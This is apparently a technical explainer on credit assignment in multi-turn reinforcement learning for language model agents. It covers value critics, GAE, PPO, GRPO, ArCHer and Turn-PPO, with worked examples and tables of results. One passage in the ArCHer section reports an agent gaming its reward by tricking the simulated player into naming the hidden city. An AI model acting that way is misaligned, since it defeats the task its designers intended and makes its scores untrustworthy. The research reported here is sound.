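# Value functions and written critiques as ways to assign credit in multi-turn reinforcement learning for language models

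## Multi-turn tasks, delayed rewards and the two kinds of critic

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by having it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts, and raising the probability of the outputs that scored well. When the task is a single question, each output gets its own score. An agent works over many turns, where a turn is one complete model output (a message, a search, or a call to a software tool) followed by the environment's response. Often the only score comes after the last turn and depends on whether the tests pass or the customer has the right order.

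The training algorithm then has to estimate how much each turn contributed to that outcome. This is called the credit assignment problem. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) traces the term to Marvin Minsky in 1961. Psychologists who study behaviour call it the distal reward problem. Language model researchers have two main ways to add information beyond the outcome itself. They can train a value critic, a model that predicts the eventual reward as a number. Or they can have a language model write a critique of what the agent did, and turn the text into a reward, a revised action or a training target.

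### An agent task as a decision process

The usual formalism is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a rule by which each action leads to a next state, and rewards. Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), in *ArCHer*, apply it to language model agents at two levels. At the upper level the state is the whole history of the interaction so far,

$$s_t = (q, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}),$$

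where $q$ is the task description, each $a$ is a complete model output and each $o$ is the environment's response. At the lower level every token (a word or word fragment, the unit in which a language model generates text) is an action of its own, and the state is the history plus the tokens already written in the current turn. Their example is a web agent that types "search[queen-sized bed, black]". That is one action at the upper level and several at the lower one, and the reward is 1 if the agent can buy the correct item and 0 otherwise. The choice of level matters because it sets how many decisions lie between an early mistake and the reward. An attempt of 30 turns with 1,000 tokens in each is 30 decisions or 30,000.

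The history doesn't include the full state of the environment. For example, an agent sees the results of its database queries but not the whole database, so the process is only partially observable. Zhang (2026) points out in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, that an action that looks bad in hindsight may have been the best choice given the information the agent had, or a sensible attempt to get more.

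Most of what follows uses one small example. It is a shortened version of one that *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) takes from *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer service conversations in which a language model plays the customer. The agent must get an explicit yes before it changes an order. The retail rules, which *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) reproduces, also let the agent modify the items in an order only once, though it can still change the shipping address afterward.

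A customer wants to exchange two items in the same order. At turn 1 the agent looks up the account. At turn 2 it finds a replacement for the first item, and the customer agrees to it. At turn 3 it submits the modification. At turn 4 it reports the change and the customer brings up the second item, but by then it is too late to exchange it. The final reward is 0. The tool accepts a list of items, so an agent that had asked about other changes before turn 3 could have made both exchanges in one call.

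### Values, advantages and the credit for each turn

Write $\pi$ for the policy, the model in training, and $r_t$ for the reward at turn $t$. Three quantities carry most of the theory:

$$V^\pi(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{l \ge 0} \gamma^l r_{t+l} \,\Big|\, s_t\Big], \qquad Q^\pi(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{l \ge 0} \gamma^l r_{t+l} \,\Big|\, s_t, a_t\Big], \qquad A^\pi = Q^\pi - V^\pi.$$

$V$ is the expected future reward from a state under the policy, and $Q$ is the expected future reward after taking a particular action in that state. The advantage $A$ is how much better that action is than the policy's average action there. The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With $\gamma = 1$ and a single final reward of 0 or 1, $V$ is the probability of success.

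Suppose that a value critic puts the chance of success at 0.50 before turn 1, then 0.55, 0.60 and 0.10 before turns 2, 3 and 4. (The numbers are invented.) The simplest estimate of a turn's advantage is the change in the forecast, which is the temporal-difference (TD) residual:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

The four turns get credits of +0.05, +0.05, −0.50 and −0.10. These credits add up to −0.50, the gap between the first forecast and the outcome, and nearly all the negative credit goes to the premature modification.

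Turn 4 received −0.10 even though the agent did nothing wrong there. The critic's forecast was 0.10 because one customer in ten drops the second exchange. Attempts with such a customer have a residual of +0.90 at turn 4 and the other nine in ten have −0.10, so the average is zero. A single residual is therefore a noisy estimate of the advantage. Its accuracy also depends on the critic's. If the critic had missed the significance of turn 3 and left its forecast at 0.60, turn 3 would have received 0 and the harmless report at turn 4 would have received −0.60.

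The critic has to learn $V$ from experience, and there are two basic ways to train it. A Monte Carlo estimate uses the outcomes of completed trajectories (a trajectory, or rollout, is the full record of one attempt), so after this failure every forecast moves towards 0. TD learning moves each forecast towards the next reward plus the forecast at the next state. If each update covers a tenth of the distance to its target, the forecast before turn 1 falls from 0.50 to 0.45 under Monte Carlo and rises to 0.505 under TD learning. TD targets contain the critic's current errors, but they need only one turn and the state after it. This makes it easier to learn off-policy, from a replay buffer of data that earlier versions of the policy collected. Another option is to restart from the state before turn 3 many times and average the results, but that requires restoring the shop's database and the simulated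 customer exactly as they were.

The same trade-off comes back when the critic's forecasts become credit for the policy. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues analysed in 2015, blends the residual at a turn with those that follow it:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l \, \delta_{t+l}.$$

At $\lambda = 0$ this is the one-step residual. At $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate forecasts cancel, leaving the actual return minus $V(s_t)$. Applied to the failed attempt, with $\gamma = 1$, the formula gives:

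| Turn | Forecast before the turn | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Looks up the account | 0.50 | +0.05 | −0.06 | −0.44 | −0.50 |
| 2. Agrees the first exchange | 0.55 | +0.05 | −0.23 | −0.52 | −0.55 |
| 3. Modifies the order | 0.60 | −0.50 | −0.55 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| 4. Reports the change | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

At high $\lambda$, the two useful opening turns get almost as much blame as the mistake, but the estimate is better protected against a bad critic. At $\lambda = 1$, it adds no bias to the policy update however wrong $V$ is, because $V$ is only a baseline that does not depend on the action. Below 1, an inaccurate $V$ does add bias. Schulman and colleagues consider bias a worse problem than variance because more data reduces variance, while bias can leave training at a poor solution even with unlimited data.

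### PPO and GRPO

A policy-gradient method raises the log-probability of each action in proportion to its estimated advantage. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO to limit how far one batch of data can move the policy. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of the action under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. PPO maximises

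$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\big],$$

typically with $\epsilon = 0.2$. For the modification at turn 3, with an advantage of −0.50, training lowers the action's probability until it reaches 80% of the old one, after which the objective gives no reason to go further on that batch. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with no limit at all. PPO normally takes its advantages from GAE, so it trains a value critic alongside the policy, using the squared error of the forecasts. In language models the usual implementation treats tokens as the actions and computes a value at every token.

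GRPO, from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), keeps the clipping and drops the critic. The policy makes $G$ attempts at the same task, and each attempt's advantage is its reward relative to the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)}.$$

Every token the model wrote in attempt $i$ gets this same number. Text that the environment returned gets none; *CriticSearch* (2025), for instance, masks search results out of the gradient. If four attempts at the shop task earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so every turn of the success gets about +1.73 and every turn of each failure gets about −0.58. The exact figures depend on the convention, as *OR Else* (2026) notes. Dividing by the sample standard deviation gives −0.50 for the failures, and the version Zhang uses, which doesn't divide at all, gives −0.25. GRPO removes the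 critic, which is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). However, it often needs many more samples per prompt, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

GRPO can still learn which turn mattered by averaging over many attempts. If all four attempts begin with the same account lookup, the lookup receives +1.73 once and −0.58 three times, which cancel out. Premature modifications occur mostly in failed attempts, so their penalties accumulate. The credit is right on average but very noisy in any one attempt, so the agent needs more attempts to learn. If all four attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal.

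### How long agent trajectories are

How much the noise matters depends on length, and four turns is short. Zhang gives these typical ranges:

| Setting | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 1 | 10,000 to 30,000+ |
| ALFWorld and WebShop (text-based household tasks; a simulated shop) | 5 to 20 | 5,000 to 30,000 |
| WebArena (tasks on realistic websites) | 10 to 30 | 30,000 to 100,000 |
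| SWE-bench (repairing real software) | 20 to 100+ | 100,000 to 500,000+ |
| OSWorld (operating a desktop computer) | 50 to 100 | 200,000 to 1,000,000 |

Recent measurements are similar. The agent runs in *Interlock* (2026) average 27.6 turns, 42 tool calls and about 84,300 tokens. Length also varies with the model. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reports medians of 39 to 42 turns on SWE-bench for a model with 30 billion parameters and 70 to 74 for one with 550 billion.

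Spreading one reward over more decisions gives less information about each one, but nobody has a good general formula for how much this affects training. Zhang estimates that stretching a pass-or-fail task from one turn to 100 makes the signal for each action roughly 100 times weaker relative to the noise. Zhang also makes a safer statement elsewhere in the survey, that no universal multiplier based on length alone exists, since the variance also depends on the baseline and on how the actions correlate.

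### A number or an explanation

A value critic scores turn 3 at −0.50. In the example from Hong and colleagues, a written critique of the same turn first predicts that the first change will go through and that a later request to change another item will fail. It then describes the action as suboptimal because it does not allow for further changes. The same language model uses this critique to produce a revised action, asking the customer about other modifications before submitting anything. The policy can then be trained to produce the revised action without seeing the critique, which is a form of distillation. Hong and colleagues also train the model that writes the critiques to predict outcomes in text, which makes it a language critic.

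They argue that value critics "compress rich failure modes into a single scalar". In the example, a credit of −0.50 makes the premature modification less likely, but the freed probability goes to the policy's other likely actions, which may include the same modification in different words. The policy learns to ask first only if it happens to ask in some attempt and gets a better result by doing so. A written critique makes the question available after one failure.

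The case for the number starts from the fact that outcomes can correct it. Anyone can check a value critic by its explained variance,

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(R - V)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)},$$

which is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for a critic no better than the mean. No reference text exists against which to score a critique in the same way. A value critic also needs no one to tell it the rules. If the shop had never written down its limit on modifications, the forecast after turn 3 would still fall once enough attempts had failed there, while a language model asked for its opinion, with no training on outcomes, might well approve of the modification. And a wrong critique comes with no equivalent of the guarantee at $\lambda = 1$: if the advice is bad, a policy trained on it learns the bad advice.

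GRPO uses neither a value function nor written critiques, so it is the baseline for both. Either kind of critic uses computation that GRPO could use for more attempts, so a fair comparison gives each method the same total compute budget. Zhang read 42 credit assignment papers in full and found that only 19 fully matched the model, data and budget between the methods they compared. Zhang's survey, which covers work up to the end of July 2026, leaves open whether language model critics will prove more effective than value-based methods.

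## A value function over turns and a policy over tokens: ArCHer

In 2022 two overlapping teams at UC Berkeley trained value critics for dialogue agents but defined an action differently. *CHAI* (Verma, Fu and colleagues, 2022) treats a whole message as one action. Its agent sells items in negotiations based on Craigslist advertisements. A language model (GPT-2 medium) writes five candidate replies, and a Q-function scores each one by the reward it predicts for the rest of the negotiation. Against five simulated buyers, the best variant closed 88.7% of its sales and earned 67% of the list price on average, counting a failed sale as zero. The language model on its own closed 32.9% and earned 21%. The Q-function never changes the language model, so the agent can do no better than the best of the five replies.

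Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, made each token an action. Their method, ILQL, learns $Q$ and $V$ at every token and uses them to adjust the probabilities of a model $\pi_\beta$ that has learned to imitate the data:

$$\pi(a \mid h) \propto \pi_\beta(a \mid h)\, e^{\beta (Q(h,a) - V(h))},$$

where $h$ is the text so far. On a task where the agent asks questions about a hidden picture, this beat a message-level version of the same algorithm and generated text about four times faster. A well-tuned CHAI did about as well, but it ran at less than half the speed and was more sensitive to its settings.

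So the early evidence favoured learning values over tokens, at least for short dialogues. But one-step TD learning then has to pass the reward back through every token of the conversation, which is a problem when the reward is far away. Zhou and colleagues report that ILQL took more than ten days to converge on one of their tasks, while simple imitation of the best attempts took less than a day.

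Zhou and colleagues presented their own method, ArCHer, at the ICML conference in 2024. Its critic works on turns and its policy works on tokens. Zhang calls ArCHer the pioneering work on hierarchical credit assignment for language agents.

### How the two levels fit together

The lower-level decision process begins when the agent starts a message and ends at the end-of-sequence token. The only reward comes at that token and is the upper-level critic's estimate of how good the finished message was. Zhou and colleagues note that hierarchical methods outside language modelling often have a high-level policy that sets subgoals for a low-level one. ArCHer has only one policy, and its upper level is the critic.

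The critic has two parts, trained with two losses:

$$J_Q(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s') \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[(Q_\theta(s,a) - r - \gamma V_{\bar\psi}(s'))^2\big],$$

$$J_V(\psi) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\phi(\cdot \mid s)}\big[(V_\psi(s) - Q_{\bar\theta}(s,a))^2\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the replay buffer and $\pi_\phi$ is the current policy.

In the shop example, suppose $\gamma = 1$ and the buffer contains the turn where the agent submitted the modification too early. The first loss moves $Q$ for that message towards the reward, 0, plus the forecast at the next state, 0.10. For the second loss, the current policy writes several new messages from the same point in the conversation. $Q$ scores these messages, and the simulated customer never sees them. If a third of them submit the modification (scored 0.10) and two thirds ask whether the customer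 wants any other changes (scored 0.85), $V$ moves towards the average score, 0.60.

Old data stays useful because the target for $Q$ does not depend on how likely the current policy is to repeat the stored message, and $V$ comes from the current policy's own messages. A Monte Carlo target would instead reflect what the old policy did in the rest of the conversation. When Zhou and colleagues replaced TD learning with Monte Carlo regression, using data from the three latest policies, the agent learned faster at first but then failed to improve reliably.

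The bars over $\theta$ and $\psi$ mark delayed copies of the networks, which move a small step towards the current ones after each update:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow (1-\tau)\bar\theta + \tau\theta.$$

Without slowly updated target copies of $Q$ and $V$, every change in $V$ would immediately shift the target for $Q$, and vice versa. Zhou and colleagues also train two versions each of $Q$ and $V$, as separate output heads on a shared encoder, and use the smaller of the two predictions for each function. Training a policy to get high scores will lead it to messages whose value the critic overestimates, and two critics are less likely to overestimate the same message.

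The policy then learns from the advantage, $A = Q - V$, with REINFORCE, an early and simple policy-gradient method. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D},\; a^{1:L} \sim \pi_\phi(\cdot \mid s)}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{L} A(s, a^{1:L}) \log \pi_\phi(a^i \mid s, a^{1:i-1})\Big],$$

where $a^i$ is the $i$-th token of a message of length $L$. In the shop, every token of a premature modification gets −0.50 and every token of a message that asks first gets +0.25. This step needs no contact with the environment, because $Q$ stands in for the rest of the conversation.

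Improving one turn at a time can improve the whole conversation because $Q^\pi$ includes the rewards expected from later turns. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, prove that if a new policy's messages have at least as high an expected $Q^\pi$ as the old policy's in every state, then the new policy is at least as good over the whole conversation. The result requires the true $Q^\pi$, which a learned critic only approximates.

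Credit within a turn is still crude because all the tokens share one advantage. Zhou and colleagues offer an optional fix: they train a second baseline to predict the message's advantage from its opening tokens, then subtract that prediction from the actual advantage. This helped greatly on a game with longer and more varied messages, but it requires training another network. *VETTA* (2026) goes further and trains separate value heads for turns and tokens on one backbone. It had a higher overall success rate than both critic-based and critic-free baselines on all four benchmarks.

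In most of the experiments, each ArCHer iteration collects 128 attempts, then makes 50 critic updates and 3 policy updates. Only the critic trains for the first 10 or 20 iterations, because until it is trained, its estimates would be random and of no use to the policy. The discount is between 0.9 and 0.98 per turn. This range suits the short tasks Zhou and colleagues used, but at 0.95, a reward 50 turns away keeps only 8% of its weight.

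### Learning from a fixed dataset

ArCHer can also train offline, from a fixed set of recorded attempts. Overestimates are more dangerous in this setting because the agent can't try an overrated message and find out that it fails. Zhou and colleagues change both levels to deal with this.

For the critic they use implicit Q-learning (IQL), which ILQL also builds on. It fits $V$ with an asymmetric squared error,

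$$L_2^\tau(u) = |\tau - \mathbf{1}\{u < 0\}|\,u^2, \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

where $\tau$ is now a setting between 0.5 and 1. At $\tau = 0.9$, an error counts nine times as much when $V$ is too low as when it is too high. In the shop, $V$ before turn 3 would settle at about 0.81 instead of 0.60, close to the value of the better message. The critic therefore estimates what a good policy could achieve using messages like those in the data, without searching over messages the data doesn't contain. (Zhou and colleagues print the difference as $V - Q$, which would pull $V$ towards the worse message. This is presumably a slip, as Snell and colleagues have it the other way round.)

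Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) trains the policy to imitate the recorded messages, weighting each by $e^{\beta A}$. With $\beta = 3$, the policy would imitate the question about further changes more than nine times as strongly as the premature modification.

The offline test was Twenty Questions, where the agent loses a point for each turn until it guesses a hidden word, so a complete failure scores −20:

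| Critic and policy update | Average return |
|---|---|
| IQL with AWR | −14.1 |
| SARSA (no preference for better actions) with AWR | −14.5 |
| IQL with REINFORCE and an imitation loss | −15.3 |
| Imitation of the best attempts only | −15.4 |
| Imitation of all attempts | −16.8 |
| IQL with REINFORCE | −20 |

Using the critic gives a modest improvement of 1.3 questions over imitating the best attempts, and Zhou and colleagues describe the offline study as preliminary. The collapse of plain REINFORCE offline is more striking. The same update works online, so it seems to depend on new attempts to correct the critic. In a test by Snell and colleagues, AWR was more sensitive to hyperparameters than ILQL's way of adjusting probabilities, with standard deviations in score across settings of 2.82 and 0.46 respectively.

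### What the theorem compares

Zhou and colleagues back the choice of turns with a theorem. It considers two critics that learn from the same data with the same one-step TD procedure, one over turns and the other over tokens, and it bounds the expected squared error in their advantages. The token-level bound is larger by a factor of

$$\gamma\sqrt{L},$$

where $L$ is the maximum number of tokens in a turn. For $\gamma = 0.95$ and $L = 64$ this is $0.95 \times 8 = 7.6$.

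With 64 tokens per turn, a discount of 0.95 per turn is equivalent to about 0.9992 per token. Errors in TD learning build up over roughly $1/(1 - \text{discount})$ steps, which is 20 turns or about 1,250 tokens. The ratio in the proof is $\gamma L$, or 60.8. But each turn also supplies 64 token-level examples, and 64 times more data cuts the statistical error by a factor of 8, so the net ratio of token-level to turn-level error is 60.8/8 = 7.6.

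The factor grows with turn length and would be 30 at 1,000 tokens per turn. The full statement in the appendix also has a second error term, which shrinks more slowly as data accumulates. The ratio for that term is $\gamma L^{3/4}$, or about 21 at 64 tokens per turn.

These ratios all compare worst-case bounds, not measured errors. On a given task, the token-level critic's error could be much less than 7.6 times the turn-level critic's. The theorem also doesn't cover the usual form of PPO, where a $\lambda$ close to 1 carries the outcome back to early tokens without relying on the critic's prediction at every token in between.

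Both bounds need two assumptions. The first, Bellman completeness, is that if the critic can represent a function, it can also represent the exact result of a TD update to that function. A critic that meets this condition for tokens also meets it for turns, so the turn-level condition is weaker. The second assumption is that the data covers what the policy does. If the agent never asks about further changes in any stored attempt at the shop task, the theorem gives no guarantee about the value of asking.

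Coverage is hard to achieve in long tasks. The error bound grows with the largest ratio of the probability of a history and action under the policy to their probability in the data. Since the state is the whole history, these ratios multiply token by token. If the policy is 10% more likely than the data to produce each token of a 64-token message, the ratio is about 450 after one turn and 40 billion after four. This affects both critics equally, so the bounds can still be used to compare them, but neither bound is useful for predicting how accurate a critic will be after 50 turns.

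### The experiments with GPT-2

For most experiments the policy was a GPT-2 model with about 100 million parameters and the critic was RoBERTa-base, another small language model. There were five tasks:

| Task | Goal | Turn limit | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective Game | Find the murderer in a text adventure | 60 | Points at milestones |
| Twenty Questions | Guess one of 157 words from yes-or-no answers | 20 | −1 per turn until correct |
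| Twenty Questions Subset | The same with 10 words | 20 | −1 per turn until correct |
| Guess My City | Guess one of 100 cities from free-form answers | 20 | −1 per turn until correct |
| WebShop | Buy the item a customer describes | 10 | 0 to 1, by how well the purchase matches |

The guessing games give a reward at every turn, but it is −1 whether or not the question helps. The agent can only learn which questions helped from how soon the game ends, so for credit assignment the rewards are delayed.

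Zhou and colleagues compared ArCHer with token-level PPO, with imitation of the top 10% of recent attempts, and with a version of CHAI adapted to learn online. All methods started from a policy trained to imitate mediocre play. ArCHer did better than the other methods on the four harder tasks and matched the best of them on the Detective Game. Imitation soon stopped improving. CHAI improved faster than ArCHer at first but often ended lower, probably because it only reranks a frozen model's outputs. Its runs also took about four times as long.

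In the best-known comparison, on Twenty Questions, PPO needed more than 100,000 samples to reach an average return just above −17, while ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000. PPO improved stably only when each gradient step used at least 1,024 fresh attempts, which it then discarded.

This is the source of the claim that ArCHer is 100 times more sample-efficient, which is narrower than it sounds. A return of −17 seems easy to reach, since plain imitation scored −16.8 in the offline experiments, although those may have used a different model as the simulated player that answers the questions. The figure of 1,000 is also hard to reconcile with the listed settings. On this task the critic trains alone for 20 iterations, and if each iteration collected the usual 128 attempts, ArCHer would have used 2,560 before its policy first changed.

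The comparison with PPO supports learning at the level of turns and reusing old data, but it doesn't separate their effects. It also doesn't show that value critics beat methods without them, because PPO has a value critic too, one that works on tokens (Turn-PPO later moved it to turns). GRPO, which has no value critic and appeared in the same year, was not among the baselines.

On WebShop, the GPT-2 policy trained with ArCHer scored higher than the far larger GPT-3.5 did with either of two prompting methods. No other method in the comparison did. The result is a good example of how training on outcomes can improve a weak model, but the policy was evaluated on the same 100 shopping requests used in its online training.

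With only the latest 48 attempts in the replay buffer, learning on Guess My City was unstable, probably because the critic overfitted. Larger buffers made learning stable, but beyond a certain size, keeping more old attempts made no further difference.

Guess My City also showed that an accurate critic does not protect against a bad reward. The agent learned to trick the simulated player into naming the city, so Zhou and colleagues had to replace any answer that contained the name with a fixed refusal.

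The largest policy Zhou and colleagues trained was Mistral 7B, on the version of Twenty Questions with 10 words. It learned much faster than GPT-2 and needed no imitation stage first. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one model on the easiest of the guessing games. The researchers chose tasks on which models of up to 7 billion parameters could make progress, so they left out work with terminals, operating systems and databases. The original critic used RoBERTa-base, which reads at most 512 tokens, so it could not read the full history of a modern coding agent. ArCHer also needs thousands of attempts and rewards that a program can compute. Zhou and colleagues say that learning from live conversations with people would have to work with about 100 attempts.

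### Later tests with 7-billion-parameter models

Jiang and colleagues, at Meta, tested the offline variant of ArCHer on a more capable policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in six negotiation tasks with a single reward at the end. In each of four rounds, the current policy held 400 conversations of up to ten turns and then trained on recorded data. Their own method, IterPO, keeps ArCHer's division of labour but simplifies both halves. It fits a turn-level $Q$ to Monte Carlo returns from the latest round and then runs ordinary single-turn GRPO with $Q$ as the reward. These are the discounted returns on new scenarios:

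| Method | Craigslist | Ultimatum | Deal or No Deal | CaSiNo | Job Interview | Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| PPO on recorded data | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| GRPO on each turn's immediate reward | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| ArCHer | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| ArCHer with a frozen 7B critic | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
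| IterPO | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

On new scenarios, ArCHer beat both the starting policy and PPO in all six tasks, but it beat the GRPO baseline, which ignores later turns, in only three. On the scenarios used in training, ArCHer's best round scored below the starting policy in three tasks, for instance 0.67 against 0.77 on Ultimatum. It is unclear why ArCHer did so much better on the new scenarios.

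Jiang and colleagues replaced the RoBERTa critic with a larger one, a frozen copy of the 7B policy with only a small value head trained on top, and returns fell in every task. IterPO did well with the same frozen design, so the critic's size can't fully explain the drop.

IterPO leads in five of the six tasks, which supports using a turn-level $Q$ but counts against the claim that this $Q$ needs TD learning. The result need not contradict the earlier experiment in which Monte Carlo regression failed, because IterPO refits its critic each round using only data from the current policy. The two methods also update the policy differently, so the table can't show how much of the gap comes from the critic.

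A test from November 2026 is less favourable to ArCHer. Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, built a shopping game in which the agent must work out which object a customer means. The agent can ask up to three questions, each of which lowers its reward by 0.1, and the game ends when it names an object. They adapted ArCHer to a 7B Qwen model that had already learned to imitate a near-optimal player. The model's average reward was 0.938 before ArCHer training and 0.918 over five runs after it.

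The losses came on games that needed several questions, where credit assignment matters most. When two questions were needed, the agent asked exactly two in 64.7% of games, down from 89.1% before training. When three or more were needed, it asked the right number in 34.2%, down from 66.7%. Its usual mistake was to ask one question too few before answering.

A policy that imitates a near-optimal player has little room to improve, and GRPO didn't improve it either. The only reinforcement learning method to match the starting point of 0.940 kept the language model frozen and trained a value critic to choose between a question and an answer that the model had written. This is close to CHAI's original design.

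These later tests are all short. The shopping game allows three questions, and most negotiations lasted three to five turns by the end of IterPO's training. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Monte Carlo estimates may become less reliable over very long horizons, where TD learning could do better.

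## Value critics since ArCHer: turn-level PPO, privileged information and generated reasoning

ArCHer's turn-level critic worked well with GPT-2 but less reliably with 7-billion-parameter policies. Researchers still working on value critics disagree about what limits them. Some blame the time step, because the usual PPO critic estimates a value at every token even though conversations advance in turns. Others think critics lack information that would be easy to provide during training, such as the reference answer. Still others think a single pass through a network is too little computation to predict how an attempt at a hard problem will end. Each view has led to a method that beat critic-free training in its inventors' experiments, but the method based on the third view has been tested only on single responses, mostly to maths problems.

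### One value and one probability ratio per turn

*Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) changes little in PPO except the time step, which becomes a turn. It uses the turn-level states and actions from ArCHer. The critic is a language model with a value head, trained on the discounted return from each turn onward. It makes one forecast per turn, at the last token before the response begins. GAE then runs over turns, as in the shop example, and every token of a response gets the same advantage.

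Unlike ArCHer, Turn-PPO learns $V$ but not $Q$, and it estimates how good a message was from what happened after the agent sent it. It therefore depends less on the critic, but each round of training requires new attempts.

Li and colleagues argue that a token-level critic must handle two very different kinds of step. Within a response, each step adds one token, but between responses, a single step may add a whole page of search results. They think the critic averages over the two. This is plausible, but they measured only the resulting policies, not the critics' errors.

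The probability ratio in PPO also becomes a ratio for the whole response:

$$\rho_n = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_n \mid s_n)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_n \mid s_n)} = \prod_{k=1}^{L} \frac{\pi_\theta(a_{n,k} \mid s_n, a_{n,<k})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_{n,k} \mid s_n, a_{n,<k})},$$

where $a_{n,k}$ is token $k$ of the response at turn $n$. Suppose an update makes each token of a 64-token message 1% more likely. Token-level PPO has 64 ratios of 1.01, all well inside its limit of 1.2. The turn-level ratio is $1.01^{64}$, or 1.89, so a message with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update.

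Turn-PPO clipped far more often than token-level PPO on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and Li and colleagues attribute its steadier training to the clipping. But longer messages reach the clipping limit with smaller changes per token, about 0.02% on average at 1,000 tokens. They mention using the geometric mean of the token ratios (1.01 in this example) as a possible remedy. *T2SPO* (2026), which reuses the turn-level ratio, keeps the summed log-ratio between -20 and 20 for numerical stability. A 1,000-token message reaches the upper cap when its tokens become about 2% more likely on average.

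Both test tasks were multi-turn: WebShop, and Sokoban, where a wrong push can be impossible to undo. These are the average rewards:

| Task | Policy | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, no reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, with reasoning | crashed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-3B | crashed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
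| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-7B | crashed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

Where GRPO training didn't collapse on WebShop, GRPO did about as well as token-level PPO, and Turn-PPO led by only 0.02 or 0.03. So the main benefit of a critic on WebShop was that training didn't collapse. On Sokoban, the turn-level critic also clearly raised the reward, although Li and colleagues don't report how much results varied across training runs.

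Three changes to GRPO failed to prevent crashes in the WebShop setting where it crashed most often. Removing the division by the standard deviation of rewards didn't help, nor did removing the penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Spreading the same number of attempts over more questions only delayed the crash. The paper concludes that the underlying problem is giving every turn the same noisy advantage, but it doesn't test critic-free methods that give turns different credit.

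*VETTA* includes one of those, GiGPO, which compares actions that different attempts took from the same environment state. Its experiments are a useful independent check on Turn-PPO. The success rates below are for multi-turn tasks, with a 3B vision-language model on Sokoban and a 7B model on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments:

| Method | Sokoban, sparse reward | Sokoban, dense reward | ScienceWorld |
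|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 28.7% | 60.9% | 38.1% |
| GiGPO | 63.8% | 47.7% | 40.2% |
| Token-level PPO | 35.4% | 29.2% | 40.6% |
| Turn-PPO | 78.1% | 78.7% | 50.7% |
| VETTA | 84.9% | 80.7% | 52.2% |

Turn-PPO beats both critic-free methods in every column. Token-level PPO, which also has a critic, does much worse than GRPO on Sokoban with dense rewards, so a critic alone does not guarantee better results than critic-free methods. Results elsewhere are more mixed. On ALFWorld, Turn-PPO reached 94.3% against GiGPO's 90.2% with a 7B policy, but GiGPO was ahead with a 1.5B policy. On WebShop, token-level PPO beat Turn-PPO at both sizes.

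Turn-PPO is also hard to tune. Li and colleagues found that the critic's learning rate had to be 5 to 10 times the policy's, and that even slight changes to either could destabilise training or make it fail completely. They settled on $10^{-6}$ for the policy and $10^{-5}$ for the critic. PPO did best with a single attempt at each question, while GRPO did better with more. A batch of 32 attempts can therefore cover 32 questions with PPO, compared with two in their basic GRPO set-up. They think the variety of questions stops the critic from overfitting.

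Turn-level steps make the discount $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ easier to set. Li and colleagues report that in token-level PPO both had to stay at exactly 1, because even a slightly lower value, compounded over thousands of tokens, reduces the final reward to almost nothing by the first turn. Over turns, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.9$ worked best. Those values suit tasks of about ten turns. They give the final reward a direct weight of 32% in the credit for an action ten turns earlier, but only 0.3% for one fifty turns earlier. In a fifty-turn task, credit for the early turns would come almost entirely from the critic's forecasts, so their accuracy would matter much more.

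### Hidden reference material: SWEET-RL

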